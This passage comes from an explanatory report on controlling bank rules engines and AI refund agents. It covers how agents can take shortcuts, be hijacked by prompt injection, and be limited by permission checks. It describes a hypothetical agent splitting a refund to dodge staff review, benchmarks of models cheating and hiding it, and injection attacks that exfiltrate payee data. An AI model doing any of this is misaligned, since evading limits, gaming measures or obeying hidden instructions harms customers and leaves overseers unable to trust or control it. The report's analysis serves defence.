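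A monitoring engine also needs a test in which analysts review transactions just below a threshold. If they find many that the bank should have reported, the threshold is too high. A TD Bank executive told an oversight committee that the bank would run this test for each of its rules, but the Justice Department found that it tested only one of about 40 between 2018 and 2022. US guidance on model risk excludes fixed rules, so a bank may have to decide for itself how often to run such tests.

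The EU is more specific about trading algorithms, many of which are sets of fixed rules. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), a firm must test them away from its live systems, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise each substantial update. The firm must also record who made each change and who approved it. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

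Even a well-tested rule can behave differently in live use, so a bank can release it in stages. The refund bank might apply a new rule to 1% of cases for a week, have staff check the results, and then extend it. Knight installed its code in stages, but the orders that used it did not begin until 1 August, when they reached all eight servers, so the stages did not test how the code would handle those orders. An automatic comparison of the code on each server would have found the one without the new code, and the SEC thought a simple double-check by a person could have found it too.

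The bank also needs a way to reverse a release. If the new rules use a new flag, the bank has to restore the old rules and the old flag together, and hold incoming cases until it has done both. It should practise the reversal before the release, because technicians under pressure are likely to try the obvious step first, as Knight's did.

### Finding what never reached the engine

Regression tests and replay can miss a transaction that never reaches the engine. To find it, the bank has to compare the transactions the engine checked with those the bank processed. If the refund bank's complaints system opened 1,000 cases last month and the engine decided 960, somebody should look for the other 40, which may turn out to be the fees of exactly £50. The count of opened cases has to come from a system that doesn't depend on the engine, or both counts will leave out the same cases.

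TD Bank made this kind of comparison only when it was replacing its rules engine. In 2023 and early 2024, at least four presentations to executives showed that the new system would cover far more than the old one. According to one presentation, it would cover an additional $220 billion of transactions a month, an increase of 123%. FinCEN found that the bank did nothing to reduce the risk until one of its regulators learned of the gap. A bank therefore needs to decide in advance who must act on such a gap and how soon.

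Totals can match even when individual fields are wrong. The wires wrongly coded "US" would have appeared in both counts, so the bank also needed to check a sample of country codes against the banks that received the money. EU trading firms must reconcile their own logs with records from exchanges and brokers, and must do so in real time when those records are provided in real time.

### Hard limits outside the engine

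Testing makes a bad rule less likely, and hard limits reduce the damage if one gets through. In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market. Its credit and capital thresholds apply to each customer and to the firm as a whole, and its error checks must also catch duplicate orders. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

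Limits on totals matter for a fault like Knight's because its trades averaged about 100 shares, so a cap on the size of a single order would probably not have stopped them. Knight had a limit on prices, but it did not apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, and all 212 orders were of that kind.

The market access rule had been in force for just over a year when the router failed. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked, and concluded that they satisfied the rule. They had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million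 in its first enforcement action under the rule.

The EU requires similar limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. It also requires a throttle that disables an algorithm after it has repeated a strategy a set number of times and keeps it off until a designated member of staff switches it back on. A throttle that counted the orders leaving Knight's router could have stopped Power Peg if Knight had set the limit low enough.

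ESMA calls a limit of this kind a hard block and expects firms to stop traders from getting round it, including by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. The refund agent that turned an £80 fee into two £40 fees did the same thing. A bank can prevent this by limiting the total refunded for each charge. ESMA and national supervisors reviewed firms' limits in 2024, after a sudden crash in Nordic markets in 2022. Most firms had built the limits into their trading, but practices varied and were not always robust.

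### Stopping the engine

A kill switch is an external control that immediately halts an automated process. The EU requires trading firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, on any or all exchanges. ESMA (2017) has explained that firms do not have to connect every system to a single button, but they must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Without that information, a firm might have to cancel all its orders to stop one fault.

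Knight needed to disconnect its router, which would have kept sending new orders even if staff had cancelled the existing ones. The SEC found that Knight's staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. EU rules require firms to be able to shut down a trading algorithm without disrupting the market. If Knight's loss had grown evenly, at about $10 million a minute, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have avoided roughly $400 million.

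People hesitate to stop a system that thousands of customers rely on, especially when they don't yet know what is wrong. The refund bank can make that decision easier by agreeing beforehand that anyone on duty may stop the engine if refunds exceed twice the usual number for that hour. Staff would then handle new cases, so a false alarm would only delay some refunds.

A kill switch does not help when an engine does too little. Switching off TD Bank's monitoring would have left even more transactions unchecked. A monitoring engine needs an alarm for signs that it is checking too little, such as a sudden fall in the number of transactions it receives or a rule that has produced no alerts for months.

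### When fixed rules are worth keeping

A rules engine gives the same answer every time if the rules and the fields stay the same, so a bank can test it at every threshold and tell a customer exactly why it refused a refund. Fixed rules also make faults easier to trace. The SEC could explain Knight's loss by pointing to a flag, a counter and a server that a technician missed. But a rule that a bank can explain to its customers is also easier for them to exploit, so banks often keep their fraud-detection thresholds secret.

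Monitoring rules also produce false alarms, and reducing these can leave suspicious activity undetected. When TD Bank considered adding all its high-risk countries to its rules for cash-machine withdrawals, it found that monthly alerts would rise by more than 250%. Staff recommended also changing another setting to reduce the number. In 2018 the bank had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts and handled fewer than 60% of alerts within its target time. It later estimated that it would need almost three times as many anti-money-laundering staff to handle its new system's alerts. These figures measure the workload at one understaffed bank, not the number of false alerts or the normal workload elsewhere. Still, a bank that cannot review its alerts has a strong reason to switch rules off, and analysts who see too many false alarms may start dismissing real ones.

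TD Bank had too many alerts in some places and none in others, partly because it applied the same thresholds to a sole trader as to one of the country's largest companies. A $50,000 deposit might be unusual for a window cleaner but routine for a supermarket chain. Separate thresholds for different groups of customers can reduce both false alarms and missed suspicious activity, while keeping the rules fixed and testable. A bank can also write a rule that compares customers with their own past behaviour, which TD Bank had not done.

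For the refund bank, fixed rules work well when a few reliable fields settle a complaint, as when the bank charged a £35 fee twice, but badly when the answer depends on what the customer wrote. A customer may explain that she missed a payment because she was in hospital, or that a member of staff promised to waive the fee. Nobody can write a condition for every such reason, so these complaints end up in the backlog that the manager gave to the AI agent.

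## What new risks arise when software interprets a goal?

The manager's instruction to clear the backlog by Friday leaves out what counts as a good reason for a refund and what to do with a case that needs more time. The agent decides both as it works, and the bank may learn what it decided only after the money has moved.

### The agent's loop

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe an agent as an AI model that repeatedly calls tools in a loop to complete a task set in ordinary language. For one complaint, the loop might run like this:

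1. **Read the goal.** The agent starts with the manager's instruction, the bank's standing instructions and a description of each tool.
2. **Gather context.** It opens a case in which a customer disputes a £90 charge, and looks up the account history.
3. **Plan.** The model works out what to do next, such as checking whether a refund is due.
4. **Call a tool.** The agent sends the details to the rules engine.
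5. **Read the result.** The engine returns "send to staff", and this answer joins the context.
6. **Continue or stop.** The agent plans another step, or treats the case as finished and opens the next one.

The agent chooses each step after reading the result of the last, so it can take different steps for two similar complaints. It can even take different steps when given the same complaint twice, because a model may give different outputs for the same input. The bank therefore learns less from one correct answer when testing an agent than when testing a rule.

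Whatever the agent reads stays in its context while it works on the case, so if it misreads the date of a charge in step 2, it may plan every later step around the wrong date. Step 6 is also a weak point because "clear the backlog" includes no test of whether a complaint was answered fairly.

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Suppose the bank lists everything the agent may do: read case files, look up accounts, open a case, query the rules engine, request a credit of up to £50, write to customers and close a case. The agent is allowed to open cases because one letter often contains several complaints. The ledger enforces the £50 cap and accepts only one credit per case.

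The engine has sent the £90 dispute to staff, who have a three-week queue, so the case would still be open on Friday. The agent opens a second case for the same charge, enters £45 in each and consults the engine again. The engine approves both refunds because each is under £50. The ledger posts them and the agent closes both cases, having taken only actions on the bank's list.

The bank sends larger refunds to staff because some are not due, and the agent has bypassed that check, even though the bank may well have owed this customer £90. The split can also delay the customer's next refund. The rules engine sends customers to staff once they have had three refunds in 12 months, and it counts the two halves separately. A customer with one earlier refund now has three, so she waits three weeks the next time the bank wrongly charges her £35.

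The split also weakens the limit on total exposure. The refund account could pay out at most £20,000 because it could not open disputes, but each case the agent opens raises that limit by £50. If 300 complaints in the backlog concern £90 charges, the agent could pay out £27,000 on them without staff reviewing any of them.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. A company lets a purchasing agent spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. The agent makes three $90 purchases in one day, each within the first limit, for a total of $270. If the company checks each purchase separately, even a perfectly accurate check will miss the breach, because no single purchase contains the evidence. A check that keeps a running total will catch it.

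The problem in the paper's insurance example is harder to fix. An insurer requires staff to review any application with three or more material exceptions, meaning departures from its guidelines that matter to the decision. The software finds four. In three separate steps, it then corrects an address, removes a past loss as a duplicate, and treats a discrepancy in floor area as too small to matter. Only one exception remains, so the application never reaches staff. The software was authorised to take each step, but together the steps bypassed a review that staff were required to do. A running total would not help here, and the insurer would need to recount the exceptions from the original documents. Both examples are illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

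Limits on combined actions are still rare in practice. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources on controlling agents and named such limits as one of two main gaps. A bank that buys a permission system should therefore check whether the system adds up an agent's actions.

### Four possible causes of a split refund

The ledger shows two £45 credits but not why the agent made them. There are four likely causes, and they need different remedies.

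The goal may be ambiguous. Suppose the bank's policy sends "refunds over £50" to staff. The £50 limit could apply to the whole charge or to each payment. An agent that applies it to each payment has made a mistake that a new clerk might make, and clearer wording could prevent it.

The agent may have taken a shortcut that meets the measure but defeats its purpose, which AI researchers call reward hacking. In this case, the policy clearly requires staff to review the whole charge, but the manager counts closed cases. The split raises that count because one complaint becomes two closed cases. Rewriting the policy won't help much if the agent already had a clear one. The manager needs a better measure, such as the share of complaints that a reviewer judges fairly settled.

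The agent might also make a plain error. For example, it might misread a statement that shows the £90 charge on two lines and conclude that the bank charged £45 twice. Such mistakes are more likely in long tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong and the errors are independent. A 20-step case then has an 18% chance of containing at least one error, and a 50-step case has a 39% chance. Agents do correct some of their own mistakes.

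Finally, someone may have written a complaint that tells the agent to pay in two parts, an attack known as prompt injection. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a study of how people authorise agents' actions, includes a scripted attack in which a compromised agent tries to reach a $500 total through ten $50 payments. An innocent misreading by the agent could leave the same pattern of split payments in the ledger.

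The bank can tell the causes apart by rerunning the case on a copy of its systems, changing one thing at a time. It should run each version perhaps 20 times, because the agent's behaviour varies between runs.

| Change before rerunning the case | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| State that the £50 limit applies to the whole charge | The splits stop | Ambiguous goal |
| Remove the deadline and the count of closed cases | The splits stop | Shortcut |
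| Remove the customer's message | The splits stop | Prompt injection |
| Change nothing | The agent splits the refund only once or twice in 20 runs | Plain error |

The causes can also combine. An agent with a deadline may choose the more convenient reading of an unclear policy, and then either of the first two changes might stop the splits.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 43% of them as overeagerness and 6% as reward hacking. This suggests that users complain more often about agents doing too much than about agents gaming a measure, though users may not notice a well-hidden shortcut. Nobody has verified the reports, and many come from websites where programmers discuss software.

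### How often agents take shortcuts

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks in which they could cheat, for example by skipping a verification step. In 72% of the episodes where a model cheated, it explicitly justified doing so in its written reasoning. The refund agent's log might likewise contain a plausible reason for the split, and a reviewer in a hurry might accept it.

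*Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that simple changes to the test environment reduced cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or about 88%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models were no less successful at the tasks. For the refund bank, a comparable change would be a ledger that limits the total refunded for each charge. But models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder ones. If the bank tests its agent on simple complaints, it may underestimate the problem, because the backlog consists of difficult ones.

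The newest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan. It reports the share of runs in which agents using each of 20 models cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

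Gray Swan set the scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. A refund agent could similarly close a complaint that a colleague was still investigating.

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, so a bank's choice of model could matter a great deal. But the rates don't predict how many of a bank's refunds will go wrong, because its tools and instructions differ from Gray Swan's. A 0.8% rate doesn't mean that 5,000 complaints will lead to 40 bad decisions. The rates also don't measure money lost, and they are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

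Models also cheat outside Gray Swan's scenarios. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that most models would not admit to it afterwards.

### The confused deputy

Prompt injection is dangerous because an agent has authority that the person writing to it lacks. Computer scientists call such a program a confused deputy, a term from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to the system directory where it kept usage statistics, but that directory also held the company's billing records. A user without access to those records asked the compiler to save output under the billing file's name. The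 operating system checked only whether the compiler could write to the file, so the compiler overwrote the records.

The refund agent is in a similar position, because it can look up accounts and request credits, and it reads complaints in which customers can write anything. Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as untrusted content being acted on with a person's authority. The ledger receives a valid request from the agent's account, with nothing to show whether it came from the manager's goal or from a sentence in a customer's complaint.

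An agent is harder to protect than Hardy's compiler. The compiler took a file name from the user, and a programmer could have added a check on that name. An agent reads ordinary language, which mixes instructions with information, and it would be much less useful if it ignored every instruction it found. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a tool's documentation has to influence an agent for the agent to learn to use the tool. At the refund bank, a policy document might read "ask for a receipt" and a complaint might read "please send the refund to my new account". The agent should follow the policy but check the customer's request, though both are requests in plain English. Some defences therefore depend on where each piece of text came from.

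A manipulated agent can also do harm without paying anyone. *FinHarness* (2026), a study of safety controls for financial agents, describes a test in which an unprotected agent looked up a user's details, searched the user's payees and emailed the results to a Gmail address. Looking up payees and sending emails could both be routine tasks for a bank's agent.

### How often prompt injection works

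AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, places hostile text in material that an agent reads during a task, and one group of its tasks simulates banking. Researchers still use it. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) uses the banking tasks to test nine open models against four types of attack, with 144 cases for each type. But a fixed set of attacks soon goes out of date. Some defences that once blocked every attack in a test have since failed against attackers who adapted to them, as Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

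Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition with prize money. Participants had to make an AI agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply to the user. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, some of them financial. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now old models.

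A stranger writing to the refund bank would probably succeed less often than the competition's participants, who could read the agent's conversation before they attacked and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks occur. But a stranger can send many complaints. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 200 would succeed. In the competition, successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts.

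*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, covers newer models and longer office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. Attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4% against Grok 4.5. Across the original 21 models, the rate was 34.9%. PromptArmor based its attacks on ones its own researchers had found, and as a vendor it has a commercial reason to show that the threat is serious. The rates are not comparable with the competition's, so they don't show that newer models are easier to manipulate.

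Benchmarks from PromptArmor and Gray Swan suggest that a bank should test for shortcuts and prompt injection separately. Claude Fable 5.2 and the older Claude Opus 5 have the same prompt injection rate in PromptArmor's benchmark, but Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Fable 5.2 in Gray Swan's. Google's newest models are among the strongest against prompt injection in both companies' tests, yet they cheat more often than OpenAI's newest models.

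The results also depend on how researchers decide whether an attack worked. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that includes some older models, an AI judge counted 19.6% of the attacked runs as compromised, while a simpler automatic check counted 15.4%. Attacks also made agents worse at their assigned tasks. According to the AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, one of the older models, completed 77.5% of its tasks without an attack and 62.6% under attack. At the refund bank, a similar drop could mean wrong answers for honest customers.

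*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) includes tests of customer-service agents, which are closer to the refund bank's agent. Attacks hidden in material that Claude Opus 4.6 read succeeded 2.9% of the time. Among agents that used other companies' models, financial fraud was one of the easiest harms to cause by instructing the agent directly, but one of the hardest through hidden text. A dishonest employee who can give the refund agent orders may therefore be a bigger threat than a customer who hides instructions in a complaint. The bank should restrict who can change the agent's goal as carefully as it restricts who can post a payment.

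### The record of real losses

Few well-documented public cases exist to compare with these tests. OWASP, a software security organisation, still ranks prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models, although incidents have been limited (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). Christodorescu and colleagues describe 11 real attacks on agents, but these involved coding tools and general assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, not a bank's payment agent. In the unverified user reports, 41% of incidents did no real damage and 3% were severe.

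The public record is thin, but banks may have had losses that it doesn't include. A bank may absorb a small loss without announcing it, or never notice an attack that leaves no trace in the agent's reply. Even large failures can take years to become public, as TD Bank's did. There may also have been few chances for a large loss, because many banks still keep agents away from customers' money.

### Errors that an agent might catch

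The risks have to be weighed against the mistakes that rules and people already make. An agent can read a letter from a customer who missed a payment because she was in hospital, and check the attachments for the hospital's confirmation. A clerk could do this too, but might miss the confirmation at the end of a long shift. An agent might also have caught one of TD Bank's errors. If a foreign wire had the country code "US" but a French address, an agent reading the whole record could have spotted the mismatch, whereas a rule that checked only the code could not.

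Some of the best evidence for this view comes from insurance. Kurady and colleagues cite a report by AIG, a large US insurer, on an early system it built with Anthropic and the software company Palantir. By AIG's own figures, the system cut the time it took to review business more than fivefold and raised data accuracy from 75% to over 90%. If these are right, errors fell from 25 in every 100 pieces of data to fewer than 10. But if AIG used the time it saved to review five times as much business, it could have up to 50 errors where it used to have 25.

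The fall in fraud losses at the international bank whose agent proposes detection rules also suggests this, though analysts there review every rule. Such reviews are not always reliable. Kurady and colleagues cite studies in which reviewers relied too much on automated recommendations and oversight became less effective as automation increased. Fatigue may also keep a clerk from checking an agent's decisions, just as it can keep them from reading complaints properly.

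The refund bank can compare its agent with its staff by having both decide the same 500 complaints without seeing each other's answers. Where they disagree, an experienced reviewer could decide who was right without knowing which answer came from the agent. The bank should count wrong refunds and wrong refusals separately, because an agent that refunds everyone will never wrongly refuse a customer. The trial only requires the agent to read cases and recommend decisions, so it doesn't need permission to post credits.

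## How can an agent's authority be limited to its task?

An agent that only recommends decisions needs no permission to post credits. Once the bank lets the agent pay refunds, the bank has to assume that the agent will sometimes misread its goal, take a shortcut or follow an instruction hidden in a complaint. The limits on the agent's authority determine how much harm it can do when that happens.

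### A check outside the model

The bank could write "never refund more than £50" in the agent's instructions. The model would usually comply, but the instruction would be in the same context as the customer's complaint, and a cleverly worded complaint might override it. A safer design puts a separate program between the agent and its tools. The program passes on only the tool calls that a written policy allows. It doesn't read the complaint or the agent's reasoning, so text that persuades the agent doesn't change what the agent may do.

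*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) explains that the tool call is a good place for this check because an agent affects other systems only through its tool calls. Every call has a fixed form, with a tool name and a list of arguments such as an account number and an amount. A simple program can test whether an amount is under £50 more reliably than any program can test whether a paragraph of reasoning is sound.

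Amazon Web Services' guidance *Secure agent tool usage* recommends authorising every tool call against a policy before it runs. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks for building agents and found that they controlled which tools an agent had but did not check each call by default. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers handle the risks of agents, only 9 of 35 participants restricted which data and tools their agents could reach.

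The check also has to be the only route to the ledger. If the agent holds the ledger's key, it can skip the check and log in directly. The bank should keep the key in the checking program, which adds it only to calls it has approved.

### Where a bank can narrow access

Surapani and colleagues list five levels at which least privilege can apply to an agent. The table shows a possible limit for the refund agent at each level.

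| Level | Limit for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Visible tools | The agent has no tool for opening accounts or changing addresses |
| Current step | The posting tool becomes available only after the rules engine returns "refund" |
| Arguments | The credit must go to the account named in the case and be no more than £50 |
| Returned data | An account lookup returns the disputed fee and its date, not the full statement |
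| Delegation | A second agent that drafts letters cannot post credits |

Hiding tools is the easiest of these, but it does little to restrict a tool the agent needs. An agent with an unrestricted posting tool can credit any amount to anyone, so limits on the tool's arguments matter most for payments. Privacy, which the exposure bound doesn't cover, depends most on limiting the data that tools return.

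Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a limit on each role's permissions and a list of prohibited combinations. The refund bank might let one agent read customers' histories and another email outside addresses, but let no agent do both.

### Rules about each call

In Progent, a policy is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and sets conditions on the arguments. A rule for one complaint might read:

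allow post_credit when amount ≤ 50 and account = 20417

Progent applies the "forbid" rules before the "allow" rules and blocks any call that matches neither. The check doesn't use an AI model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

However, a model does write the policy. It drafts the first version from the user's request, before it has seen anything an attacker could have written, and can revise it as the agent learns more. For example, if the first version allowed a credit to any account, the model could restrict the credit to account 20417 once the agent had looked up the customer.

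Revising a policy is risky because the new information may contain a prompt injection. Progent therefore compares each new policy with the old one. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. A solver, a program that proves or disproves logical statements, checks this for all possible arguments. Lowering the refund limit from £50 to £40 passes. Lowering it to £40 while adding a second account does not, because a £10 credit to that account would be newly possible. An expansion of this kind needs approval, either from a person or under a setting chosen in advance. Between approvals, the agent's authority can shrink but never grow.

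### Permissions that come in bundles

A bank that runs its own ledger can write rules as narrow as it likes, but an agent that uses an outside service, such as Gmail, usually has to choose from the permissions the service offers. Many services use OAuth, a standard for giving one program limited access to a user's account in another. OAuth groups permissions into bundles called scopes, and more than one scope may allow the same operation, as is the case for 24 of 37 operations in Google Calendar.

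Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, choose among scopes mathematically. The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope works out from the service's documentation which scopes would cover it. It then solves this problem:

minimise Σ cost(s) × x(s), so that the chosen scopes cover every planned operation

Here x(s) is 1 if MiniScope chooses scope s and 0 otherwise, and the cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows. The user approves any new scopes, and a fixed program then checks each call against the approved scopes.

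Zhu and colleagues also used this method to examine the connections that ChatGPT and Claude offered to other services in late 2025, and found six that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra operations included changing and deleting emails, although ChatGPT advertised only reading them. Excess requests are common in ordinary web software too. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) cites research by Dimova and colleagues, who found unnecessary scopes in 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web.

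A task doesn't always have a single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's choice depends on its cost model, and that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best answer is unique. Suppose the refund agent needs to see one customer's fees. One scope lets it read everything about that customer, and another lets it read the fees of every customer. Neither scope contains the other. A solver that counts operations would choose the second because reading fees is a single operation, even though that scope exposes far more people.

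Scopes also don't restrict a call's arguments, so once a user has granted a scope for posting credits, MiniScope won't stop a hijacked agent from crediting the wrong account. If the user chose "Always allow", the permission outlasts the task. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorising each call correctly and maintaining least privilege for as long as a permission lasts. MiniScope can check every call and still leave the agent with access it no longer needs.

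### Permissions derived from the task

A spending cap also allows more than most tasks require. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a $500 limit does not mean that an agent told to pay $100 may pay $499. The paper's system, PAuth, is designed to authorise only the payment the user asked for.

Suppose a user writes "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account". Chase's server uses a model to translate this request into a formula for the call it should receive, which is a transfer to Citi of the Citi balance divided by four. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi. It does not accept $101, or $100 to anyone else, without asking the user.

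Chase must also know that the $400 figure came from Citi, because a hijacked agent could invent one. Citi therefore sends the balance in a signed "envelope", which records how Citi produced the number. The agent can carry the envelope to Chase but can't change its contents without invalidating the signature.

At the refund bank, the formula could allow a single credit equal to the disputed fee, and only if the rules engine returned "refund". The ledger would need a signed fee from the card system and a signed decision from the engine. This would stop the agent from splitting a £90 refund into two £45 credits, because neither would equal the fee.

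But PAuth assumes that the user has written an unambiguous task and reviewed it carefully. "Clear the backlog by Friday" is too vague for the ledger to calculate anything from. The bank would have to write a separate task for each complaint, such as "refund the fee disputed in case 8812 if the rules engine approves it". That works for routine refunds, but the bank could automate those without an agent. It is harder when a customer missed a payment because she was in hospital, since somebody still has to decide whether her reason is good enough.

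A simpler approach is to have people write the permissions. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), researchers give the agent a credential that lists the actions and records allowed for one task, and the model cannot add to the list. One version also ties the credential to a private key, so a thief who copies only the credential can't use it. That version passed all eight of the researchers' prepared tests, including a stolen credential and a replayed request. The tests show that the software works as designed, but they don't measure how much work it would take to write such a list for every complaint.

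### Only the tools for the next step

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) changes which tools are available to an agent as it works. Before deployment, AgenTRIM analyses the agent's code and runs the agent to identify its tools. In a test on 500 agent configurations, it found 99.7% of the tools and listed none that did not exist. It then labels each tool, by default as low-risk if the tool only reads information and high-risk if it changes something.

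At each step, AgenTRIM limits which tools an agent can use based on the calls the agent proposes. If the calls are all low-risk, the agent keeps access to every low-risk tool. If they are all high-risk, the agent gets only the tools it proposed to use. If the calls are mixed, such as looking up an account and crediting it, AgenTRIM allows the lookup and defers the credit to a later step.

In AgenTRIM, a second model then judges each high-risk call. It sees a short summary of the task's progress but not the agent's reasoning, so that reasoning can't directly influence the decision. The summary draws on earlier tool results, though, and hostile text in them might influence the second model. This makes AgenTRIM more open to manipulation than a fixed rule, but nobody has to write a rule for every kind of payment in advance.

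### How well the systems worked

The results below come from each system's own developers. ASB is a prompt injection benchmark like AgentDojo, with ten scenarios.

| System | Source of the limits | Test | Effect on attacks | Effect on legitimate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model drafts rules; expansions need approval | AgentDojo and ASB | AgentDojo: success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. ASB: it fell from 70.3% to 3.9% | Completion stayed about the same |
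| MiniScope | A solver chooses scopes; the user approves them | Invented requests for ten real applications | Not measured | Not measured |
| PAuth | Each server's model translates the user's task | 100 tasks and 634 altered calls | Blocked all 634 calls | Accepted all 100 tasks |
| AgenTRIM | Risk labels and a second model | AgentDojo, with 97 tasks and 629 attacked versions | Success fell substantially | Completion rose |

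These tests measure different things. For PAuth, researchers altered the calls directly, for example by changing an amount or a recipient, so the test shows that the check works when an agent has already gone wrong. For Progent and AgenTRIM, they planted hostile text and tested whether the agent acted on it.

Progent's main tests used GPT-4o, now an old model that was easy to attack. When Shi and colleagues tested an agent using Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. That is still a large proportional reduction, but the policy has fewer attacks to stop when the model is stronger.

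Most of Progent's benefit came from the first policy. With no later updates, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 2.5%. This is encouraging for a bank, because a fixed policy is easier to test and explain. Only 6% of updates expanded the agent's permissions, so a person would have had few to approve. The 1.0% result assumes that a careless user approved all of these expansions. When a careful person reviewed the policies instead, no attacks succeeded.

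Sources disagree somewhat on how much Progent reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. Betser and colleagues report a clear drop, using figures from an earlier version of the Progent paper, but the current version reports almost none. AgenTRIM takes about 1.85 times as long as an unprotected agent and costs about twice as much to run.

MiniScope adds only 1–6% to running time, but it takes up more of the user's attention. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. A manager with thousands of complaints to clear might soon approve every request without reading it.

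### What several agents can do together

Even if a bank gives each agent only the permissions it needs, one agent can still influence another's decisions. Suppose a refund agent writes case notes, and a second agent reads them before approving the refund agent's credits. The refund agent can then influence the approval of its own credits through what it writes in the notes.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, offers a way to find such arrangements before anyone switches the agents on. The theory starts by measuring how far apart two permissions are in the organisation:

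d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

The bank arranges its systems in a tree, with the whole company at depth 0, divisions at depth 1 and teams below them. D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both systems. F runs from 1 to 2 and is higher for more sensitive systems. If the ledger and the case notes belong to different teams in the same division, D is 1. With F at 1.75, the distance between them is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. With the same F, two systems in different divisions would be 0.875 apart.

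One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The theory counts this influence only when the distance between the relevant permissions reaches a threshold, θ. For a shared file, these are the first agent's permissions to write and the second's permissions to read. A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

1. No agent has two permissions further apart than a set limit, even after adding the permissions of every agent it can influence.
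2. The bank has explicitly allowed every influence that reaches the threshold.
3. No two agents form a dangerous combination. This includes an agent that can influence its own approver, an approver that can influence the agent it approves, and a chain of influence that connects areas the bank wants to keep separate.

The refund agent and its approver fail the third condition if θ is 0.2, because the refund agent can write to the ledger, which is 0.22 away from the notes the approver reads.

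Parisel's main result about these combinations is that lowering the threshold θ never removes one, because a lower threshold can only add links between agents. A bank that starts with a low threshold will therefore find every combination that a higher one would reveal. Any larger group of agents that includes a dangerous pair is also dangerous.

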